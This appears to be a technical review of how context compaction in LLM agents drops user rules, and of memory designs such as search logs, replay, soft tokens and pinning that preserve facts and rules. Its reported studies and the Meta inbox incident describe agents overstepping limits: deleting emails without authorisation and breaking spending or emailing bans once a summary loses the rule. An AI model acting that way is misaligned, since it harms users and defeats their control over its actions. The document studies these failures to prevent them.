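Losing a rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents do so, using nine tasks. In each, the agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, then works through harmless requests before receiving one it cannot fulfil without breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's last tool call, for example the address an email is sent to, so the main result does not depend on a model's judgement.

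| Model | Violations with no rule | Rule in full context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The study graded 1,323 episodes across seven conditions, including deliberate attacks and a defence, so each column of the table is based on 189 episodes and each model's figure on 27. Two models broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never been given it, which Chen attributes to summaries that present the pending task as normal. DeepSeek committed 16 violations after compaction and 10 when never given the rule, a difference that could be due to chance.

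The evidence that missing rules cause the violations is stronger. Three other models judged, by majority vote, whether the summary in each of 81 compaction episodes still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in 40% of the 63 episodes where it was missing and in none of the 18 where it was present. In another test, GLM-5.1 committed no violations with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. Its violation rate was 60% with a summary that omitted the rule, and fell back to zero when the rule was restored to the same summary.

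Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The next table shows violations on the five tasks with company-specific rules, and each cell covers 15 episodes.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

When GLM worked from another model's summary, it broke rules in half of the cases. Its good result in the first table therefore comes mainly from the summaries it writes, not from greater caution when it acts.

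Compaction increased violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit or a required language, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's identity number. Models have learned such norms in training and often follow them without a reminder. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved, but it added 50 points when the rule came from the user and 33 when it came from a tool.

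The 30% average depends on how short the summaries were. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The study deliberately used a tight limit, so a product that allows longer summaries may do much better.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, wrote that she had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it rapidly delete her inbox. Business Insider covered the incident on 23 February. The agent had reportedly lost the instruction during the session, but we can't tell from one user's experience how often this happens or be sure of the cause.

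Wang and colleagues therefore recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's Pi prompt. The user asked for suggestions on what to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". After 100,000 tokens, the system compacted the history, and the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion. The researchers ran 20 versions, each with five different continuation messages.

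The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). In the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction, the agent deleted emails in two (8%). The sessions are not fully independent, because those that differ only in the continuation message share the same earlier history.

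When the user's next message repeated the instruction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One summary had described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so repeating a rule may not be enough when the summary states a goal that contradicts it.

### Several rounds of compaction

At Anthropic's default threshold, an agent that reads 750,000 tokens goes through about five compactions if its summaries are short. As with chained lookups, retention rates multiply if the rounds are independent, so retaining 63% per round leaves about 10% (0.63⁵) after five.

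Zerhoudi and colleagues measured this directly with Sonnet 4.6, halving the length in each round. Safety rules fell from 53% after one round to 10% after five. The two reported figures don't fit a constant rate:

| Round | Constant 63% | Constant 53% | Half the rules at 72%, half at 34% | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 28% | 32% | – |
| 3 | 25% | 15% | 21% | – |
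| 4 | 16% | 8% | 14% | – |
| 5 | 10% | 4% | 10% | 10% |

If every round kept 53% of the rules, only 4% would be left after five rounds. To go from 53% to 10% in the last four rounds, each round must keep about 66% of what remains. A likely reason for the higher rate is that rules with prominent wording tend to survive the first round and also the later ones. The fourth column shows that a modest difference between two groups of rules is enough to match both the 53% and the 10%.

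Some of this decline may come from the text getting shorter rather than from repeated summarising. If each round halves the previous output, only about 3% of the original length remains after five rounds. Sonnet kept only 24% of the rules when it shortened a text to a tenth of its length in a single step. A product that keeps its summary the same length might lose rules more slowly, although it would still have to fit new material into the same space.

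Chen reports that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. The final rate is higher than the 40% found when a rule was missing from a single summary, so Chen's test probably used more susceptible models or tasks. Later summaries may also have made the forbidden action look increasingly like the normal next step.

Colaco and Lahjouji predict that errors on the final task grow faster than linearly when an agent repeatedly summarises without access to the original. A memory that can fetch the original text should stay accurate. The measured loss of rules, however, slowed after the first round, which removed 47% of them. The next four rounds together removed another 43%, because fewer were left to lose.

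Task errors can still grow faster with each round at first when the history contains duplicates. Suppose a fact appears in two places and each copy independently has a 90% chance of surviving a round. The chance that both are gone is 1% after one round, 3.6% after two and 7.3% after three. A short test could therefore make compaction look almost harmless. For a rule stated only once, the first round is usually the most damaging.

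### Lost from the context, or ignored

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context. Chen cites Gamage (2026), *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, which found that agents comply less with prohibitions as a conversation gets longer, while compliance with instructions to do something held up better. Gamage attributes the decline to attention being diluted as the context grows, not to the rule being deleted.

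To separate the two causes, researchers need to compare a model's responses to the same request when the rule is present, summarised, absent and restated. Wang and colleagues did this for six instructions in tool-using sessions, once giving the model two answers to choose from and once letting it respond freely or call a tool.

| What the model received | Compliance, two choices | Compliance, free response |
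|---|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 43.3% | 27.8% |
| Full history with the rule | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 49.3% | 31.8% |
| Summary, followed by the rule | 97.0% | 99.7% |

When the model responds freely, compliance is about 26 points lower with the rule at the start of the full history than with the rule after a short summary. This gap is a rough measure of neglect. Compaction lowers compliance by another 42 points, leaving the model only slightly more compliant than if it had never seen the rule. When the model chooses between two options, neglect is the larger effect, accounting for 31 points compared with 17 for compaction.

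For some models, compaction even helped. With the rule somewhere in a full history of 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B-A3B complied 45.7% of the time, hardly more than the 44.5% it managed with no rule at all. With a summary, it complied 59.8% of the time. Most summaries in this test had lost the rule, but a rule is much easier to find in a few hundred tokens than in 100,000. Keeping the whole history would therefore have preserved the rule without making this model follow it.

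Chen's study found no violations with full histories, probably because they were much shorter. The large effect of compaction in that study is compatible with the strong neglect that Wang and colleagues found, since the rule was easy to follow before compaction in Chen's study but already hard to follow in Wang's.

### Why such failures are hard to notice

A summary that has lost a rule usually contains nothing false. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints from coding sessions that people had confirmed were still in force when the history was compacted. The summaries that followed contradicted only three. A reader who checks a summary for errors will seldom notice a missing rule, because nothing in the text shows that it was left out.

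An agent that loses a restriction in its summary can still make progress, because the summary contains the goal, the current state and the next steps. It may even finish sooner without the restriction, and a benchmark that scores only finished tasks would count this as success. Kiro's *Compaction*, the documentation of a coding tool, says that compaction preserves goals, decisions and technical progress and that "only the verbose middle gets compressed", but that middle includes any restriction the user mentions halfway through a session.

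Losing a rule has no visible effect until a request conflicts with it, and even then the agent may comply by chance. In Chen's tests, agents that had never received the rule still avoided a violation 53% of the time. If an agent without the rule breaks it on 40% of relevant requests, it has a 22% chance of passing three independent checks in a row. Tests of general safety norms are even less likely to reveal the loss, because models mostly follow those norms without being given them in writing.

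Logs can also mislead investigators. *Compaction*, which documents the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, points out that compaction changes only the model's input, while the agent retains the full history. If compaction drops an instruction, an investigator will still find it in that history and may conclude that the model ignored it. Only the exact input at the time of the action shows whether the model still had the instruction.

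Users can't read an encrypted state to check whether a rule survived, so they can find out only by asking the agent or watching what it does. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a common interface between agents and the programs that display them, advises agents to leave out the summary when they have no unencrypted version to show.

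## How can exact facts be kept within reach?

Compaction removes old text from what a model reads, but the system can still keep that text on disk. Reversible memory does this by compressing what the model reads at each step and storing the original where the model can fetch it. Plain text takes little space to store, so the hard part is finding the right passage when the model needs it.

### GrepMem: a log and a search command

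Grep is an old command-line program that prints every line matching a pattern. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, add a similar search to an agent that summarises its own history. Their design, GrepMem, works as follows:

1. The software around the model appends every message, tool call and tool result to a plain-text log.
2. When the context nears the limit of the model's 32,768-token window, the model writes a summary.
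3. The context restarts with the instructions, the task, the summary and a note that the full history is searchable.
4. From then on, the model can search the log with regular expressions, which are patterns that allow for variants. For example, `born in 19\d\d` matches any birth year from 1900 to 1999.
5. The search returns matching lines, oldest first, with their neighbours and the turn they came from. It can also simply count them.

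Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B with each of several memories, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers. They then tested it on ContextBench, where a model reads between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of key-value records or service logs and then answers 24 questions about them. The longest inputs are about 30 times as long as the window. The table also includes research sessions with three questions each, and questions about the recorded histories of other agents.

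| Memory | Key-value records | Service logs | Research sessions | Agent histories | Tokens processed per ContextBench input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool outputs hidden | 20.7% | 6.6% | 34.8% | 44.9% | 2.41 million |
| Summary only | 13.9% | 6.6% | 38.1% | 45.2% | 2.11 million |
| MemGPT | 99.9% | 50.0% | 39.9% | 45.4% | 8.60 million |
| GrepMem | 97.4% | 95.3% | 46.9% | 46.1% | 2.51 million |

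MemGPT, an older design, also keeps a searchable history, along with notes that the model edits. Its near-perfect score on key-value records suggests that access to the original text matters more for that task than the type of search. The service-log questions also require counting the entries that meet certain conditions. GrepMem can match a pattern and count the lines, while MemGPT searches for a fixed string and returns whole messages, five at a time. This difference probably explains most of the gap between their scores on these questions.

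ContextBench suits text search because its key-value questions contain the exact key to search for. Synthetic inputs of the same kind also made up 15% of the training episodes. On the agent histories, where many questions concern causes and changes of state, GrepMem scored less than one point higher than summaries alone and processed 2.3 times as many tokens. On ContextBench, it processed only 19% more.

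GrepMem's 8.8-point lead over summaries in the research sessions is less convincing than it looks. Before training, the summary-only agent scored 45.2% and GrepMem scored 40.9%. Training lowered the summary-only agent's score and raised GrepMem's. If we compare each method at its better stage, GrepMem leads by only 1.7 points.

### NoteBank: reading selected passages again

*History Replays Itself* (Schmidhuber, 2026) applies the principle to recurrent models. Its method, NoteBank, saves selected passages as text while the model reads, before any question arrives, and uses the model's internal features as addresses for them. When a question comes, NoteBank looks up matching passages and runs them through the model again, so their content is fresh in the recurrent state when the model answers.

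NoteBank required no training. At a million tokens, it raised Gated DeltaNet's average on six of RULER's retrieval tasks from 1.7% to 70.3%, and retrieval did not decline significantly between 4,000 and a million tokens. It adds at most 0.025% to the computation, and its storage is about 1/2,600 the size of the full cache of a transformer with the same width and depth.

The improvement makes sense because the state has to hold only a few replayed passages instead of a million tokens. Ben-Kish and colleagues obtained a similar benefit by giving each chunk of text a fresh state. But NoteBank is reversible only for the passages it saved. Most RULER needles stand out from their filler, so they should be much easier to select in advance than the right number in a file of invoices. The 70.3% average also doesn't separate facts NoteBank never saved from facts it saved but failed to find.

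### REMORY: soft tokens beside a summary

A summary may preserve a finding but lose the link to its source. *REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplements the summary with vectors called soft tokens. After the agent writes its summary, a separate memory network reads both the summary and the history. It turns each block of up to 1,024 tokens of history into 64 vectors, compresses them further if the total would exceed 4,096, and places them after the summary.

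The network learns in two stages, while the main model stays unchanged. First, it learns to produce vectors that let the main model repeat a passage. Then it learns to produce vectors that, together with the summary, make the main model's next response similar to the one it would give with the full history. This second stage trains the network to focus the vectors on information missing from the summary.

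Xia and colleagues tested this on SummHay, a benchmark in which a model must give the main insights from a large set of documents and the sources for each.

| What the model reads | Average length | Insights covered | Citation score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 96,872 | 72.5 | 56.6 | 43.4 |
| Summary | 1,393 | 67.6 | 57.0 | 39.8 |
| Summary with REMORY | 5,024 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 43.4 |

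The soft tokens improved citations but barely changed how many insights the model recovered. Extra text with the same token budget did not help. The test has only 92 queries, and the 95% interval for the gain in joint score runs from 0.7 to 6.2 points.

REMORY is not reversible by itself and still relies on an ordinary archive for exact records. However, if a model's memory includes which document supports a claim, the model can identify which document to open.

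The agent tests support this combination, because agents could search the archive both with and without REMORY. With Qwen3.8-27B, REMORY raised the average score over five runs from 35.5 to 45.3 on business workflows and from 33.4 to 41.0 on professional tasks. On research and command-line tasks, two models gained 3 to 4.5 points in single runs and received 18% to 30% fewer repeated tool results. Token costs usually fell too, but this excludes the cost of running the memory network, which has 1.5 to 1.9 billion parameters.

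### Pinning what must stay in view

An agent can search for an invoice number when it needs one, but it has no reason to search for a rule it has forgotten, so the rule has to stay in the context. Pinning keeps it there by copying chosen text, such as instructions and identifiers, unchanged through every compaction.

Some instructions need to be kept within reach more than others, because summaries drop them more often. In the coding sessions that *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* examined, summaries dropped 19% of user constraints overall. The rate was 6% for requirements on what to build, 36% for instructions on how to work, and 37% for instructions on what to leave alone.

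Users rarely mark the instructions they want to keep, so a system has to find them. Wang and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter model as an extractor. It checks each user message for lasting constraints and adds any it finds to a list, which the system attaches to the end of every summary. The next table gives averages over several summarising methods. Compliance is measured with questions that have two possible answers, so an agent that ignores the rules would still often pass.

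| Setting | Constraints kept by summary | Constraints kept by extractor | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance, with the list | Compliance, rule restated exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agent | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Research task | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

The extractor took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens in chats with hundreds of user messages, and a small fraction of a second in research tasks with only one. A list of twenty rules, at a dozen tokens each, adds about 240 tokens to every call. But the extractor reads only user messages, so it will miss a rule that the agent found in a policy document. A list that only grows will also keep rules that the user has withdrawn.

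A system that compresses text into vectors can protect exact values in a similar way. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a mask that keeps recognised exact values as ordinary tokens, although the mask may miss some fields.

Pinned text can still fail to reach the model if the software treats it like any other history. Santos-Grueiro (*Ghost in the Context*, 2026) simulated five typical agent setups with more text than their contexts could hold. Rolling summaries failed to preserve the rules in 7 of 10 cases of moderate overflow and in all 10 severe ones, while pinning preserved them every time. Santos-Grueiro recommends recording where each rule came from, reserving part of the context for rules, and checking before each call that all of them fit. If they don't, the system should stop rather than shorten them.

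A rule can also be kept word for word and still be applied to the wrong thing. "Don't delete this folder" no longer identifies a folder once the message that named it is gone, so a pinned rule should state exactly what it applies to.

Santos-Grueiro found no unsafe actions in 90 trials of model behaviour and therefore does not treat a missing rule as proof of harm. Chen found violations, mainly of company-specific rules, so those rules should have priority when space is limited.

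### How a search can fail

An agent can recall an exact fact from an archive only if the archive contains the fact, the agent decides to search, its search pattern matches, and it picks the right record from the results. Suppose the archive is complete, but the agent searches in 90% of the cases where it should, its pattern matches in 95% of those searches, and it picks the right record in 97% of the searches that match. The agent then recalls the fact only about 83% of the time.

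GrepMem's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 95.3% with training, although its log of the service records was complete both before and after. Training must therefore have improved how the model searched the log or used what it found.

An agent that reads a fluent summary has little reason to look for missing details. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) compares what coding agents are told about their own compaction. Pi tells its model only that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. Claude Code also warns that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. The agent can then search the transcript, but it must first suspect that a particular detail is missing.

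GrepMem compares characters rather than meanings, so it can miss a fact that is written differently from the search pattern. A search for "shipping company" will not find "Halden Freight", and a search for 4812.60 will miss 4,812.60. The pattern `4[.,]?812[.,]60` finds both, as well as the continental form 4.812,60, but the agent has to anticipate the variants. GrepMem also searches line by line, so it can miss a name that a scanned document splits across two lines. Searching by meaning would help with paraphrases, but it can confuse near-identical codes.

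A complete log keeps every old version of a fact, so a search can return a stale or wrong record. GrepMem lists the oldest matches first, ten per page by default, so a correction may not appear until a later page. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent with a simple append-only memory did worse than an agent with no memory once facts had changed (0.21 versus 0.31). *MEMOIR* (Saha, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which a system keeps retrieving stale memories because it never revises their priority. MEMOIR raises the priority of memories that supported an answer and occasionally tries neglected ones.

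Many systems store only what seems worth keeping. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes an assistant that saves lasting facts about its user in structured memory but excludes forwarded conversations and passing discussion. That rule might exclude a supplier's forwarded message about a new bank account. The assistant can save the raw text separately, so the message could still be retrieved.

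Testing each deletion can make selective storage safer, but the space saved may be small. MEMOIR checks that the relevant evidence survives before it merges memories. An audit of 100 merges found no lost evidence, but merging shrank the store by only 1.42%. When text costs little to store, keeping the original is usually better.

### An agent with 500 invoices

Suppose a company asks an agent to check 500 invoices against its orders and prepare the payments. Each invoice uses about 1,500 tokens, including tool results and the agent's own work. The whole job uses 750,000 tokens, which triggers about five compactions at Anthropic's default threshold. In the first message, the user writes, "Ask me before paying anything over €5,000. Don't touch invoices from Halden Freight."

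| Material | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The two rules, in the user's words | Pin | They apply to every invoice, and the agent won't search for a rule it has forgotten |
| Batch number, paying account, location of the log | Pin | The agent needs them constantly, and they are short |
| Original invoices, orders and emails | Keep searchable | Any detail may matter later, but few matter at any one time |
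| Number, supplier, amount, bank details and status of each invoice | Keep searchable in a ledger, one line per invoice | Uniform lines make searches reliable |
| Progress, unresolved problems, next steps | Summarise | The agent can check them against the ledger |
| Failed searches and routine confirmations | Summarise briefly or omit | The log still contains them |

Pinning the whole ledger would be safer in principle, but at 40 tokens per line it would take up 20,000 tokens. With three model calls per invoice, that would add 30 million input tokens over the job. Searching the ledger for one invoice number returns only a few lines.

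Every amount in the ledger should be in the same format, and a replaced line should be marked as replaced, with a pointer to the new one. The agent can search the ledger for a duplicate invoice number before each payment. A small program should calculate the total owed from the ledger, since grep can count lines but not add amounts, and a total copied from one summary to the next may be out of date.

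The company can test this arrangement before any money moves:

1. Plant 60 invented invoices throughout the batch, with random amounts and reference codes that the model cannot guess. Include near-identical numbers, such as 0417 and 0471, and correct ten of the invoices later in the run.
2. Plant rules in the first user message, in a message halfway through and in a policy document that the agent opens with a tool. Withdraw one of them later.
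3. Lower the compaction threshold so that the run includes ten compactions, and save the agent's state after the first, fifth and tenth.
4. Put each question to a fresh copy of the saved state, as Yang and colleagues did for agent histories, so that one answer cannot refresh the agent's memory for the next.
5. Ask for some invoices by number and others by description, and ask for a few that don't exist. For those, the agent should report that it found no record.
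6. Request a payment that breaks a rule, using a simulated bank, and have a program check the tool call. Repeat the request without the rule to see how often the agent would have behaved correctly anyway.

The log of each failed test then points to a remedy:

| What the log shows | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The fact is not in the archive | Save the raw tool output |
| The agent never searched | Require a search before every payment |
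| The search found nothing | Standardise the ledger or add a search by meaning |
| The agent used an outdated line | Mark replaced lines, and show the newest first |
| The rule was in the context, but the agent broke it | Block the action in the payment software |

If n independent checks produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So even if all 60 answers in a test are correct, the failure rate could be nearly 5%, or 24 wrong invoices in 500. To show that the rate is below one in 500, the company would need about 1,500 checks without a failure. The company could more easily have the payment software compare every amount and account number with the original invoice.
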